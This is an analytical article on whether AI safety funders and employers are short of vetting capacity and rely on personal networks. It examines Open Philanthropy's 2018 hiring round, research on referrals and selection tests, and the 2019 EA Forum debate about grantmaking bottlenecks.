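# Scarce Vetting Capacity and Insider Gatekeeping in AI Safety

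## The argument from scarce vetting and the objection to it

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. It is small, with perhaps one or two thousand full-time workers in 2026, and outside the AI companies it depends largely on philanthropy. Far more people apply for its better-known jobs and training places than are accepted. Funders and employers in the field have often attributed this to a shortage of vetting, the work of judging whether a person or project is good enough to hire, admit or fund. They call the field "vetting-constrained" because, in their view, the capacity to judge applicants runs out before the money or the able people do. Critics respond that the shortage, whether or not it is real, became a reason to hire and fund through friends.

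### The field and its funders

Much of the field grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and the rationalist community, centred on the web forum LessWrong. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues describe overlapping communities that have merged into one, held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Staff move between organisations within this community. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models, has hired former staff of two large funders and of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Outsiders are applicants without ties to any of these communities.

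Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants there, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion for AI work that year. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) has rough figures, many of them best guesses, for Coefficient Giving's staff and for the other main funders.

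| Funder | Money for AI safety | People who assess | How it finds grantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $1 billion expected in 2026 | about 30 grant staff | mostly its own search, with some open calls |
| Longview Philanthropy | $266 million in total since 2018 | about half of 25 staff | mostly its own search, with occasional open calls |
| Macroscopic | up to $100 million in 2026 | about 8 staff | mostly its own search; most proposals sent in get no reply |
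| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30–40 million a year | part-time recommenders | applications |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | about $6 million a year | part-timers, equal to about one full-time post | applications |

The two funders that work mainly from applications are the two smallest, and both depend on part-time assessors. Someone the funders don't know can still apply with a good idea to Coefficient's publicly advertised funding rounds, which in 2026 covered training programmes and similar groundwork, and people changing careers.

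People enter AI safety by taking a job, winning a grant or joining a fellowship. The jobs are at non-profits, AI companies and the funders themselves. A grant may fund a few months of one person's research or the start of a new organisation. Fellowships such as MATS pair early-career researchers with mentors. In each case, a few people who know the field decide whether to accept someone they may never have met.

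### The defence

The case for relying on people one knows has four steps. Few defenders set out all of them, but the conclusion needs each one.

1. Judging a stranger takes expert time, and expert time is scarce.
2. References and personal acquaintance are cheaper evidence of quality.
3. Relying on that cheaper evidence loses few able people.
4. The field cannot soon expand its capacity to judge strangers.

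Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had chosen people for a new research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that when "a random person applies", the thought that follows is "Well, now I have to vet you." With an acquaintance, Altair can just send a message. Altair has already vetted the acquaintance through years of conversation, so the hiring round requires no extra work, while vetting a stranger has to start from zero. The remark doesn't imply that strangers are worse.

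Employers outside AI safety face the same problem. In *Exploration for Human Capital*, Kuhnen and Oyer studied the market for business-school graduates and found that firms are less likely to hire a candidate when they are unsure how well that person fits their industry. The effect was stronger where firing and replacing people cost more.

The extra time needed to vet strangers can favor acquaintances even when both groups are equally talented. Suppose an assessor needs one hour to judge an acquaintance and five to judge a stranger, and that one applicant in five is good enough in both groups. On average, the assessor finds 0.2 good applicants per hour spent on acquaintances and 0.04 per hour spent on strangers, a fivefold difference.

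*EA is vetting-constrained* (toonalfrink, 2019) reports that one funder told a start-up it had rejected that it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects, and so "we rely more on the strength and quality of references". Whether references deserve that weight is partly an empirical question, which economists have studied in ordinary firms. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) used personnel records from nine large companies in call centres, trucking and high technology. Applicants referred by an employee were more likely to get an offer than other applicants with similar skills on paper. Once hired, they were about as productive as other workers on most measures, but they were much less likely to quit, had fewer accidents in trucking and produced more patents in high technology. So a referral carries some information that a CV lacks, but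 it seems a weak guide to ordinary productivity, and the study could compare performance only among people the firms hired.

The claim that few able people get lost has received less attention. A defender can say that the network is open, since anyone may post research on LessWrong and people who do it well become known. Defenders also appeal to adverse selection, the tendency of projects still seeking money to be worse than average because other funders have already turned them down. But the arithmetic above is compatible with very large losses. If the same assessor has 100 hours for 30 acquaintances and 500 strangers, assessing the acquaintances takes 30 hours and finds six able people. The other 70 hours are enough to assess 14 strangers, about three of them able, which leaves about 97 able strangers unexamined.

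How much it matters that the filter drops able people depends on what the organisation could have done with them. If it had six openings and filled them, it loses only the difference between the people it found and the best it might have found. If it had money for a hundred people and found only six, it loses most of what it could have achieved. Coefficient describes itself as nearer to the second situation. Muehlhauser wrote that its hiring rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned, and that having one fewer grantmaker (someone who investigates funding requests and decides or recommends which to fund) usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. If so, each able person the filter drops is a large loss, and the defence needs much better evidence that it drops few. Muehlhauser also mentioned in a footnote that much of Coefficient's success in starting new organisations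 had come from founders outside its immediate networks. That is one funder's unquantified impression, but it counts against the idea that the network already holds nearly everyone worth finding.

Defenders have more evidence for the last step. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that they would soon be distributing more than $1 billion a year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that several major funders also describe a shortage of grantmakers, and it includes an estimate that the field needs dozens more. Hiring them also requires vetting. Coefficient hires some people straight from university, but Muehlhauser explained that it can take only a limited number before it needs more experienced managers, whose time is also scarce. Both Hazell and Muehlhauser were recruiting for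 Coefficient or the wider profession when they wrote, which gave them a reason to stress the need. Still, even a well-funded organisation cannot quickly assess more people if it cannot quickly find assessors.

### The objection

Anyone who has run a hiring round can confirm that strangers take longer to judge and that references save time. The argument's other two steps, that the filter loses few able people and that vetting capacity could not have grown, are harder to check. Checking them requires looking at the people the filter removed and at how the organisation spent its money in earlier years. Critics say that defenders tend to assume both steps.

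They add that the people who assert these steps benefit from them. Relying on acquaintance lets a funder or employer keep its discretion, work with people it likes and avoid explaining its choices to those it turned away. A commenter on *EA is vetting-constrained* argued that people with power have little incentive to adopt a procedure that would reduce it. Social ties add to the concern. Transformer, whose own primary funder is Coefficient, described researchers, funders and AI company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area as each other's close friends, colleagues and partners, though its sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith. Benefiting from a claim does not make it false, but it is a reason to want evidence beyond the word of those who benefit.

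Complaints about gatekeeping usually mix three different charges, and much of the argument is unproductive because one side answers a charge the other did not make.

One objection is that the shortage is not real. After Muehlhauser's appeal for applicants, Coefficient told the people it rejected that it had received more than 1,500 applications, and a commenter on the appeal concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary. But many applications and few people to read them is what a vetting shortage would look like. Marcus Abramovitch made a better argument in the same discussion. Using rough figures of 1,400 people in the field and 50 grantmakers, Abramovitch calculated 28 workers per grantmaker and doubted that this was too heavy a load, especially since many of the 28 work at companies or in government and need no grant. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the number to compare is how many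 people *could* work in the field if someone funded them. Nobody knows that number. Evidence that assessors had spare time, or that they had fully assessed everyone and found plenty of good applicants, would settle the matter more directly.

Another objection is that the shortage is real but self-inflicted. An organisation decides how good an applicant must appear (its bar), how deeply to investigate, what to pay and how many managers to employ. Each decision affects how scarce vetting is. A higher bar, for instance, means more hours of searching for each person who clears it. Robi Rahman told Muehlhauser that if managers' time was the obstacle, Coefficient should hire more managers. Another commenter asked why it did not investigate each grant less thoroughly. Coefficient had also closed an open call to move staff towards designing new organisations and looking for founders, which takes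 far more hours per dollar than reading applications. That may well be a better use of the hours, but it was still a choice, and applicants lost the open call because of it. The point about pay is older. The EA Forum's *Constraints on effective altruism* credits Vipul Naik with suggesting in 2014 that organisations short of talent might simply not be paying enough for it, though with considerations on the other side.

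The last charge is against using acquaintance as the filter, even if the shortage of vetting time is real and has an innocent explanation. Employers have to ration their vetting hours, but acquaintance is only one of several signals that take little time to check. An employer can set a work test, a sample task resembling the job, and grade it without names. It can offer short trials; the firms that Kuhnen and Oyer studied valued probationary work because it let them learn about people they were unsure of. It can draw lots among everyone above a minimum standard, as one of Muehlhauser's commenters proposed. Each of these has drawbacks, and a good work test takes time to write and mark. A defender who shows only that time is short has not answered this charge, because they must also compare acquaintance with other quick filters.

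### The people a selector does not see

A false negative is an able applicant whom a selector wrongly rejects. (When places are few, a selector may also turn away able people without misjudging them, a loss that better vetting would not prevent.) The opposite mistake, accepting a weak applicant, is easy to notice because the selector sees the bad hire's work or the failed project's results. False negatives are harder to notice because the selector keeps no record of what rejected applicants do next. Having excellent staff therefore doesn't show that an employer's selection process works, since a process that missed nine able people for each one it hired would produce the same staff.

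The blind spot also perpetuates itself, because a firm that hires only from groups with a proven record never collects the evidence that could change its mind. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, treat hiring as a trade-off between choosing from such groups and trying people from less familiar ones to learn how good they are. They built a CV-screening algorithm that gave extra credit to applicants whose quality was less certain, and tested it on data from professional-services recruiting at a very large American company. The algorithm picked better interviewees in the sense that the firm was more likely to hire them, but this measures the firm's opinion of the candidates, not their later performance.

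Academic publishing is a rare case in which rejected work can be followed, because papers that one journal turns down usually appear in another. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* describes a study in which Kyle Siler and colleagues traced 1,008 articles submitted to three leading journals. The journals accepted 62. Of the 946 they rejected, 757 were published elsewhere, and these were cited less on average than the accepted articles. However, the journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited articles, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. Expert judgement is still informative. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* reports a study of economics journals in which, even among rejected papers, those with better reviews went on to collect more citations. But a filter can be right on average and still miss the very best, and if a few people produce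 most of a field's value, the misses matter more than the average. Citations are an imperfect measure of worth, but they can at least be counted for a rejected paper that is published elsewhere, while a rejected applicant to an AI safety organisation often leaves nothing comparable to count.

Whether the defence holds therefore has to be settled case by case, with questions that bear on the steps defenders tend to assume.

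- Was evaluation time the limit? If the money or the places ran out first, the defence does not apply, however busy the assessors were.
- What stood in for evaluation? It might have been a reference, a famous university, a record of posting on the right forum, or a graded task. These let in different people.
- Who was at a disadvantage? The likely candidates are outsiders, people without elite credentials, people who live far from London and the Bay Area, and academics whose papers the field may not read.
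- Did the organisation expand its capacity when it had the money? A shortage in its first year is easy to excuse. The same shortage five years and several hundred million dollars later needs more explaining.
- Did anyone check the rejected pool? A selector can follow what rejected applicants went on to do, or can fully assess a random few of those whom the quick screen dropped. At five hours each, ten strangers would take fifty hours, enough for a first rough idea of whether the pile held one able person in five or one in a hundred.

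## Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy advertised for "generalist" research analysts, who would evaluate its past grants and examine its reasons for choosing one cause over another. The jobs were not specific to AI, but Open Philanthropy was a main funder of AI safety. It did much of what critics of hiring through friends ask for, advertising widely, setting work tests and grading them with the names removed. It also published some figures on where its best applicants came from.

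### Five hires from a strong pool

Muehlhauser, who managed the round, described it in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019). Staff first screened résumés. The remaining applicants took up to three paid work tests at home and then had an interview. The last stage was a three-month trial at the office, with a salary, health insurance, help with moving, and three months' severance for anyone who got no offer. Twelve people started the trial in September 2018. Nearly all worked on the same large project, an evaluation of the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme. Four got jobs. A fifth applicant did so well on the work tests that Open Philanthropy hired them without a trial. Vetting at this depth is labour-intensive. The trial took 36 person-months to produce four hires, not counting the supervisors' time.

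Muehlhauser concluded that Open Philanthropy had a strong pool of applicants but was poorly able to assess and deploy them. More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organisation's goals and its view of the risks. In most cases, though, the hiring committee could not judge well who suited the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that even a better process could shorten this to much less than four to six weeks. Much of the work was new, so staff had no finished examples to show the trialists and were still working out what some of the roles should be.

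Assessing people and deploying them are separate problems. Open Philanthropy said it could not take on most of even its strongest applicants until it had defined the work better and written training materials, which could take years. Faster vetting would not have created jobs for those people. The two problems do affect each other, since it is hard to write a test for a job that nobody has clearly defined. Within days, people were publicly disputing which problem was the real limit.

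The figure of a hundred also counts résumés, and may have included far fewer than a hundred strong analysts. Hunt (2021), writing as Open Philanthropy's recruiting manager in *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team*, said that impressive résumés had done "a surprisingly bad job" of predicting work test performance. This finding casts doubt on the résumé screen too. If résumés predict test results badly, some applicants with ordinary résumés would have done well but never got to take a test. Muehlhauser doesn't mention testing a random few of the applicants who were screened out.

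Open Philanthropy first responded to the shortage by vetting fewer people. It planned much smaller trials because trialists had found the large one stressful and unclear. It also began paying people to try out its work tests before applicants saw them. By January 2021 it had decided to enlarge its recruiting team and had opened a general application for people who did not want to wait for a vacancy. Hunt also said it is generally better to lose someone who might have fitted than to hire without enough information. This is defensible when a bad hire would do a lot of damage, but it means knowingly rejecting some able people.

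### Where the best applicants came from

Muehlhauser gave sourcing figures for three groups.

| Group | Came through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks | "Plausibly" would not have applied without its encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| 58 best performers on the work tests | 90% | 26% |
| 17 people invited to the trial | at least 10 | 7 |
| 5 people hired | at least 2 | 3 |

None of the 58 came from cold outreach, which means messages to people with whom Open Philanthropy had no prior link.

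Muehlhauser did not give the share of *all* applicants who came through the networks, so readers cannot calculate their success rate. Without that rate, the 90% does not show that the networks already hold nearly all the good candidates, as a defender could argue, or that there was favouritism, as a critic could.

The published 90% is consistent with network applicants doing either better or worse than the others, depending on how many people applied through the networks. Consider a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants in which 52 of the best 58 came through the networks. If 950 of the 1,000 had come that way, 5.5% of the network applicants reached the top group, against 12% of the other 50. If only 500 had, the rates would be 10.4% for network applicants and 1.2% for the others.

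The zero for cold outreach has the same gap. In a pool of 1,000, the average applicant has a 5.8% chance of reaching the top group. If 20 people applied because of a cold message, all 20 would miss the top group by luck alone about three times in ten. If 100 applied, all 100 would miss it by luck only about once in 400 times, so the zero would be evidence that these applicants were less likely than average to reach the top group.

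Muehlhauser did give both shares for one trait, needing a visa to work in the United States. Roughly 40% of all applicants said they would need one, compared with 30% of the best 58. An applicant who needed no visa was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to reach the top group as one who did. The same two figures for networks would have given the missing success rate. That rate still would not have explained why people in the networks fared differently, since they might be more capable or might know better what the graders wanted.

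These figures also don't make clear how closely applicants were tied to Open Philanthropy. They describe how applicants found the job advertisement, so someone who heard about the job from a mailing list and again at an EA meeting might count as a network applicant without knowing anyone at Open Philanthropy.

The column on encouragement is more informative about missed talent, though its numbers are rough. "Plausibly" meant a chance of at least 25%, in Muehlhauser's own judgement, so perhaps only four of the 15 or so people in the top group would have stayed away. Still, three of the five hires were in this category. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a smaller organisation, hired for two posts at around the same time, and its staff had to persuade two of the four people who reached its final trial to apply. If good candidates often hold back until someone writes to them, then some whom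 nobody on the staff had heard of presumably never applied, so they are missing from the figures and better grading would not have found them.

### Blind grading and familiar ideas

Open Philanthropy took real precautions against favouritism. It promoted the jobs on social media and the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote to university departments, and tried especially hard to reach people from underrepresented backgrounds. Graders marked the work tests without knowing whose they were. In *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy*, a public question session in March 2018, a staff member told applicants that the tests usually counted for more than the CV.

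Blind grading stops a grader from favouring a friend or a famous university, but it doesn't correct for a test on which friends are likely to do better. Some of the tests came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. Another was new and simulated evaluating a possible grant. Muehlhauser judged the new test somewhat informative but admitted that it "may have unduly rewarded past familiarity with particular ideas". The committee had foreseen this problem but had no time to write a better test. The GiveWell tests seemed fairer and more reliable, but they were less like the actual work.

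How much this matters depends on whether new hires needed that familiarity on their first day. Muehlhauser advised future applicants to learn the basic concepts of effective altruism, practise rough numerical estimates and train themselves to put probabilities on their beliefs. These skills are useful to a grant evaluator, but many people in the EA and rationalist communities practise them for fun, while an able policy analyst from elsewhere may never have tried them. If such an analyst could catch up with two weeks of reading, a test taken before that reading mostly measured which community the applicant came from. Sending every applicant the same reading beforehand would have been an easy way to reduce the problem.

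Wide advertising has a similar limit. The podcast in particular had an audience close to effective altruism, and the applicant pool was less diverse than Open Philanthropy wanted. Hunt acknowledged in 2021 that people outside the EA community often did not know Open Philanthropy existed, and cited new economics PhDs from leading universities as one hard-to-reach group. Open Philanthropy planned to get to know particular professors, who could then vouch for it to their best students and refer them. That would reach new people, but by adding a few well-placed contacts to the network.

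### Twenty applications and no offer

Shortly before Muehlhauser's account appeared, an applicant whom Open Philanthropy had rejected published *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) under a pseudonym. The writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. Over twelve months, the writer applied for 20 positions in research, grantmaking, operations and movement building at EA and related organisations, and received no offers. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, or perhaps twice that including the time spent searching. The writer received some payment for the time spent on four of the 20 applications.

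The writer abandoned three of the twenty applications. Five of the other seventeen reached the final stage, and two of those five included work trials that took 32 hours each, counting preparation and travel. An application to a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute took 50 hours and ended after the second work test. The application for Open Philanthropy's research analyst job took 22 hours and ended after a test in writing up conversation notes.

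Employers that rejected the writer at the last stage usually said that the application had cleared the bar but someone else had been better. If that feedback was honest, those employers recognised that the writer was qualified but had too few places. The writer was also already part of the EA community, having attended several EA conferences and asked dozens of people in the community for advice. Some employers had even sent personal invitations to apply, which the writer took to mean "I'm half-way there". So the case is poor evidence that EA employers shut out strangers. It is better evidence that the community told its own members it was short of talent when its best-known employers had far more good applicants than jobs.

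The discussion under *After one year of applying for EA jobs* also revealed a filter unrelated to personal connections. The conversation notes test had no time limit, though its instructions gave two to eight hours as the range for past applicants. The writer spent 16 hours on it, and three acquaintances spent 8, 16 and 24. The lack of a limit favoured people with free time. Another applicant described relying on savings of more than $10,000 and on parents with a spare room, and thought that EA employers were losing people in less comfortable positions. Muehlhauser replied that the missing time limit was an oversight and added one. Open Philanthropy's payments for work tests were meant to address the money problem, but they did not give applicants with full-time jobs more free time.

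Muehlhauser also wrote there that Open Philanthropy's process "probably has a high false negative rate", counting people who would have become strong fits with three months of training. A very good score on the third-stage test suggested a decent chance that the person was suitable, but a middling or low score was almost no evidence either way, because a suitable person could score badly for many reasons. Passing more people with such scores would have let through many more unsuitable ones, and telling them apart would have taken more time than either side could spare. Muehlhauser had just run the process, and this account supports the defence's first step, that judging people takes scarce expert time, but it also undercuts the claim that little talent gets lost.

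Even so, Muehlhauser urged people to keep applying, since staff could always reject a larger fraction of applicants at each stage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, agreed. Higher cut-offs keep staff hours under control, but with a test this noisy, they also exclude more suitable people. This problem gets worse as admission rates fall.

Other employers doubted that vetting had to take so long. Someone who hired engineers at Wave, a payments company, described a process of under ten hours in which a two-hour work sample removed most applicants. Charity Science, a non-profit, reported that 95% of its unsuccessful applicants spent 17 hours or less, and that only the last few reached a paid two-month trial. A commenter replied that software firms know what a good engineer does, while many EA jobs have no precedent. That reply is fair for Open Philanthropy's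 analysts, but much less convincing for the operations and project management jobs that made up a good part of the writer's list. *On failing to get EA jobs*, a similar account from 2024, again recommended that employers begin with short tasks and leave the long ones for later stages.

One employer in the discussion offered an explanation that neither side usually considers, which is fear of making a bad hire in a close community. This person had filled about 20 posts elsewhere, each in 20 to 40 hours of work, but a first hire for an EA role took eight months and hundreds of hours. The role was unusual, which may have been the main cause, but the employer had also been afraid of getting it wrong where everyone knows everyone and a dismissed recruit's version of events would spread. That fear made the employer vet for longer, although a close network is supposed to make vetting easier. Both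 offers eventually went to people about whom the employer had noted a strong gut feeling early on.

### What research finds about referrals and tests

Burks and colleagues relied on personnel records, whereas Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) used an experiment in which a grocery chain introduced paid referral programmes in randomly chosen stores. The programmes cut staff turnover by 15%. Referred workers stayed longer, but most of the gain came from workers hired without a referral, who also stayed longer in those stores. The best-supported explanation was that employees value having a say in hiring. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals, but of lower quality. Hoffman (2017), reviewing the wider research in *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, lists lower turnover and lower recruiting costs among the possible benefits and is more tentative about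 productivity.

These results only modestly support hiring analysts or grantmakers through acquaintances. Turnover is a large expense for a call centre or a supermarket, but Open Philanthropy's difficulty was judging who could do the work. A referral in these studies also means that an employee recommended a particular person, not just that the person heard about the job through a network.

There is much more evidence on tests and interviews. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) summarise their 2022 reanalysis of decades of studies in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. They measure each method by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their overall job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The last column of the table converts validity into the chance that someone who scores in the top half also performs in the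 top half, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A validity of 0 would give 50%.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | One setting in ten falls below | Top-half scorer performs in top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
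| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

The estimates fell mainly because earlier researchers had applied a large statistical correction to many studies of existing staff that needed little or no correction. The correction is meant to account for the people whose performance researchers can measure usually differing less from one another than the applicants did, which makes a test look weaker than it is. Critics answer that the correction can matter in studies of existing staff too, so some of the true values may be higher. Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen but think it is rare.

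A work sample is therefore a better guide than an informal conversation, but a single one is often wrong. About two in five people in the top half of scorers would be in the bottom half of performers, which fits Muehlhauser's experience of a test that was uninformative about most people. Using several methods together helps, and Open Philanthropy did so. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by a fixed standard, also do well in the table. They cost far less than a three-month trial, but their results vary a good deal with how well an employer designs them. The Effective Altruism Foundation held two structured interviews with each remaining candidate and thought it learned little from them.

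That organisation's experience also shows the risk of basing hiring methods on research findings. It gave all 66 of its applicants a mental ability test, partly because the leading review of the time ranked such tests first. The 2022 reanalysis ranked them much lower, and a set of studies from this century puts their validity at only 0.23. The organisation's first-stage scores had almost no correlation (−0.06) with results on its research work test, though the sample was very small. The round took about 400 staff hours, or six per applicant.

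Work samples have a further weakness for a field that wants newcomers. Sackett and colleagues point out that they suit jobs for which applicants already have the skills, not jobs that people learn after they are hired. Muehlhauser feared losing, among others, people who would have been good after three months of training. Work samples tend to rank such people below applicants who have already practised, many of whom, for these jobs, were in the EA community. Training applicants briefly before the test would be fairer to newcomers, but it would take more of the already scarce staff time.

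## The 2019 dispute over whether vetting was the constraint

Eleven days after the rejected applicant published that account of twenty applications, *EA is vetting-constrained* described the same problem from the perspective of people trying to start projects. It appeared on the EA Forum on 9 March 2019 under the name "EA person". The author was Toon Alfrink, founder of RAISE, which aimed to bring more researchers into AI safety, mainly by building an online course, according to LessWrong's *Road to AI Safety Excellence*.

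When a reader asked about the pseudonym, Alfrink explained that he had not wanted to endanger his projects by criticising people who might fund them. He did not expect a bad reaction, but one would have hurt his colleagues as well. He gave his name after readers had welcomed the post. With so few funders, other applicants may have kept quiet for the same reason, in which case more applicants were dissatisfied than the public complaints suggest. Alfrink's anecdotes name neither the start-ups nor the funders, so outsiders cannot check them.

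### Two explanations for unspent money

EA had billions of dollars and talented people who could not find work in it. Alfrink estimated that 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly use the money to employ those people, and he knew at least five of the founders. The question was why the money did not reach these organisations.

One possible explanation was that grantmakers had high standards, and thought the new organisations were not good enough and would do damage, perhaps to the reputation EA needed with universities and governments. The other was a vetting bottleneck, in which grantmakers were too understaffed to find out in time whether a new organisation was good enough, so it was safest to wait or fund an established one. Alfrink thought that both explanations were probably true, and that standards were too high.

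Alfrink's better argument holds wherever the bar for funding is set. If funders chose by quality alone, at least some new organisations should beat some established ones. Yet EA Funds, a group of funds that pool small donors' money, seemed to give almost everything to established organisations. Alfrink would have been very surprised if every one of these did more good with an extra dollar than every newcomer, particularly as they were the least short of money, and one fund manager had suggested that grantees spend grant money on child care and better electronics.

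This evidence was already going out of date. A commenter pointed out that Alfrink had cited a payout from August 2018, and that two later ones had included less established projects. Within weeks, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) listed $875,150 in grants to 21 grantees. But another commenter suspected that the earlier caution mostly reflected one fund manager's lack of time. If so, a shortage of vetting did explain the earlier grants, as Alfrink argued, though he was wrong about where the money was now going.

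### What funders did when they could not judge

The funder that admitted relying on references had already invited the start-up to an interview. It also thought another organisation was better placed to assess projects meant to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Relying on references puts outsiders at a disadvantage, because the funder may not know their referees, whereas equally able applicants who have worked in EA can name people it trusts.

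A second start-up approached at least four funders, and three of them deferred to the fourth. The fourth promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and had still not given one when Alfrink wrote in March. At one point it told the start-up that it lacked the capacity to review the application sufficiently.

When funders defer to one another, they save expert time because they don't all have to investigate the same project, but a good project then has fewer chances to be recognised. If four funders each have an independent 30% chance of recognising a particular good project, the chance that at least one does is 76%. If three of them defer to the fourth, it falls to 30%. One commenter, urging grantmakers to defer to each other less, asked readers to imagine Silicon Valley with a single venture capital firm.

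The same arithmetic can support deferring. If each of four independent funders has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of them will back it. So deferring makes sense if bad projects do serious harm, and much less sense if they only waste a little money. In Alfrink's story, though, the funder the others deferred to had no time either, and perhaps no one ever assessed the start-up properly.

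Established organisations did not necessarily face closer scrutiny. A commenter quoted Open Philanthropy's explanation for changing how it funded EA community organisations. Open Philanthropy said it was not overseeing and vetting them as much as it ideally would, and that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. When funders did little vetting, an established organisation could therefore keep its funding, while an unknown one was refused or got no answer. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a track record gives funders information. But donors who take an Open Philanthropy grant as proof of thorough vetting are relying on an assurance that Open Philanthropy did not mean to give.

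Another reader noted that the medical student in the earlier post had the opposite experience, since employers had turned the student down despite a very prestigious CV. This is probably because the employers did more vetting than grantmakers do. Employers that set long work tests, as Open Philanthropy did in 2018, could weigh the results against the CV, while a grantmaker with a few hours for each proposal has much less evidence beyond the CV.

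### The grantmakers' replies

Denise Melchin managed the EA Meta Fund, which paid for projects that build up effective altruism itself. All of its earlier grantees had come through personal networks, and it had just run its first application round. It received significantly fewer applications than expected, and Melchin could have spent more time vetting them. The fund supported about a quarter of them. Melchin was reasonably confident that about half fell below the bar and did not investigate those further. The remaining quarter looked borderline, and investigating them confirmed the first impression. Melchin concluded that the fund was short of mentoring and active outreach, not vetting. Asked again a year later, Melchin said this was still true and that the fund received about 12 applications a round.

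This is good evidence against Alfrink, because the assessor had time to spare. However, it covers only one fund, and Melchin noted that other areas were different. The fund's past may also partly explain the shortage of applications, since strangers have little reason to prepare proposals for a fund that has found every grantee through its contacts. The check on first impressions covered only the borderline cases, not the half that Melchin had dismissed.

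Claire Zabel, who had made EA grants at Open Philanthropy, thought Alfrink was roughly on the right track but that vetting was not quite the bottleneck. Open Philanthropy had already made some of the easier grants. Each further one took more effort because the case was confusing, nobody knew the people, or the team was inexperienced and needed advice. Some teams had the wrong goal, and Open Philanthropy had to talk with them until one side changed its mind. Often someone had only a vague idea and needed help with nearly everything.

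If Zabel was right, spending more hours grading proposals would achieve little, because many of them were unfinished. She wanted more experienced grantmakers who could also act as mentors. She also suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world, but did not think she wanted to, or easily could, explain why, so readers had to take the most important claim in the exchange on trust.

Jan Kulveit of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that the shortage was in the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement. A grantmaker assessing a start-up related to AI alignment often has to consult a specialist, and sometimes an expert on overall strategy. Junior specialists hesitate to endorse anything ambitious, and the few people who can make the final judgement are busy with other work. On this view, hiring more grantmakers would help less than one might expect.

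One commenter doubted that expertise mattered so much. Venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the fields they invest in, and many EA funders had told the commenter that they relied on other things, such as the strength of the founding team. Most of the projects the commenter had seen were also not technically deep. This is a fair objection to Kulveit, but it doesn't help outsiders much, since funders can judge a team's strength most easily when they already know its members.

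Later that month, in *Request for comments*, Kulveit (2019) proposed a shared evaluation service, with a trial on about ten project ideas. Each idea would get a 15-minute screening. Two referees would then spend two to five hours each on it, one concentrating on the benefits and the other on the problems. After a week of public comment, a panel would take 90 minutes to rate the idea and pass any disagreement to more senior people. Each idea would take about 6 to 12 hours in total, counting the panel's 90 minutes once rather than for each member.

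Oliver Habryka, a Long-Term Future Fund manager, thought this was far too much. In his experience, nine times out of ten a funder needed a five-minute judgement from one specific person. The two estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred, but both could be right. Five minutes is enough when the specialist has spent years on the subject and the funder knows whom to ask. For such a funder, access to a few particular people is scarce. Applicants who already know the right specialist can arrange those five minutes before applying, an advantage strangers usually lack.

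### How the bar creates or removes the shortage

Perhaps the most useful reply came from a commenter who observed that the need for vetting depends on the funder's standard. A funder with an arbitrarily low standard need not vet at all, while no amount of vetting is enough to meet an arbitrarily high one. A grantmaker's reported shortage of vetting could therefore mean either that it has too few evaluators or that its standard is too high.

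In an invented example, a fund has 100 applications that look equally good on paper, money for five grants, and 200 hours of assessors' time. A proper investigation always gives the right answer but takes ten hours, so the fund can investigate 20 projects. The table shows what happens as the fund raises its bar and changes nothing else.

| Projects that clear the bar | Average number of good projects found in 200 hours | Hours to find five on average | What holds the fund back |
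|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 10, twice as many as it can afford | 100 | money |
| 10 of 100 | 2 | 500 | assessors' time |
| 2 of 100 | 0.4 | impossible, since only two exist | good projects |

The applicants are the same in every row, but the fund's constraint changes with its bar. With the lowest bar, the fund runs out of money after using about half its hours. With the middle bar, it looks vetting-constrained and could usefully hire more assessors. With the highest bar, even 1,000 hours would leave money for three grants unspent, and the fund's managers would complain, as Melchin did, that there were not enough projects to fund.

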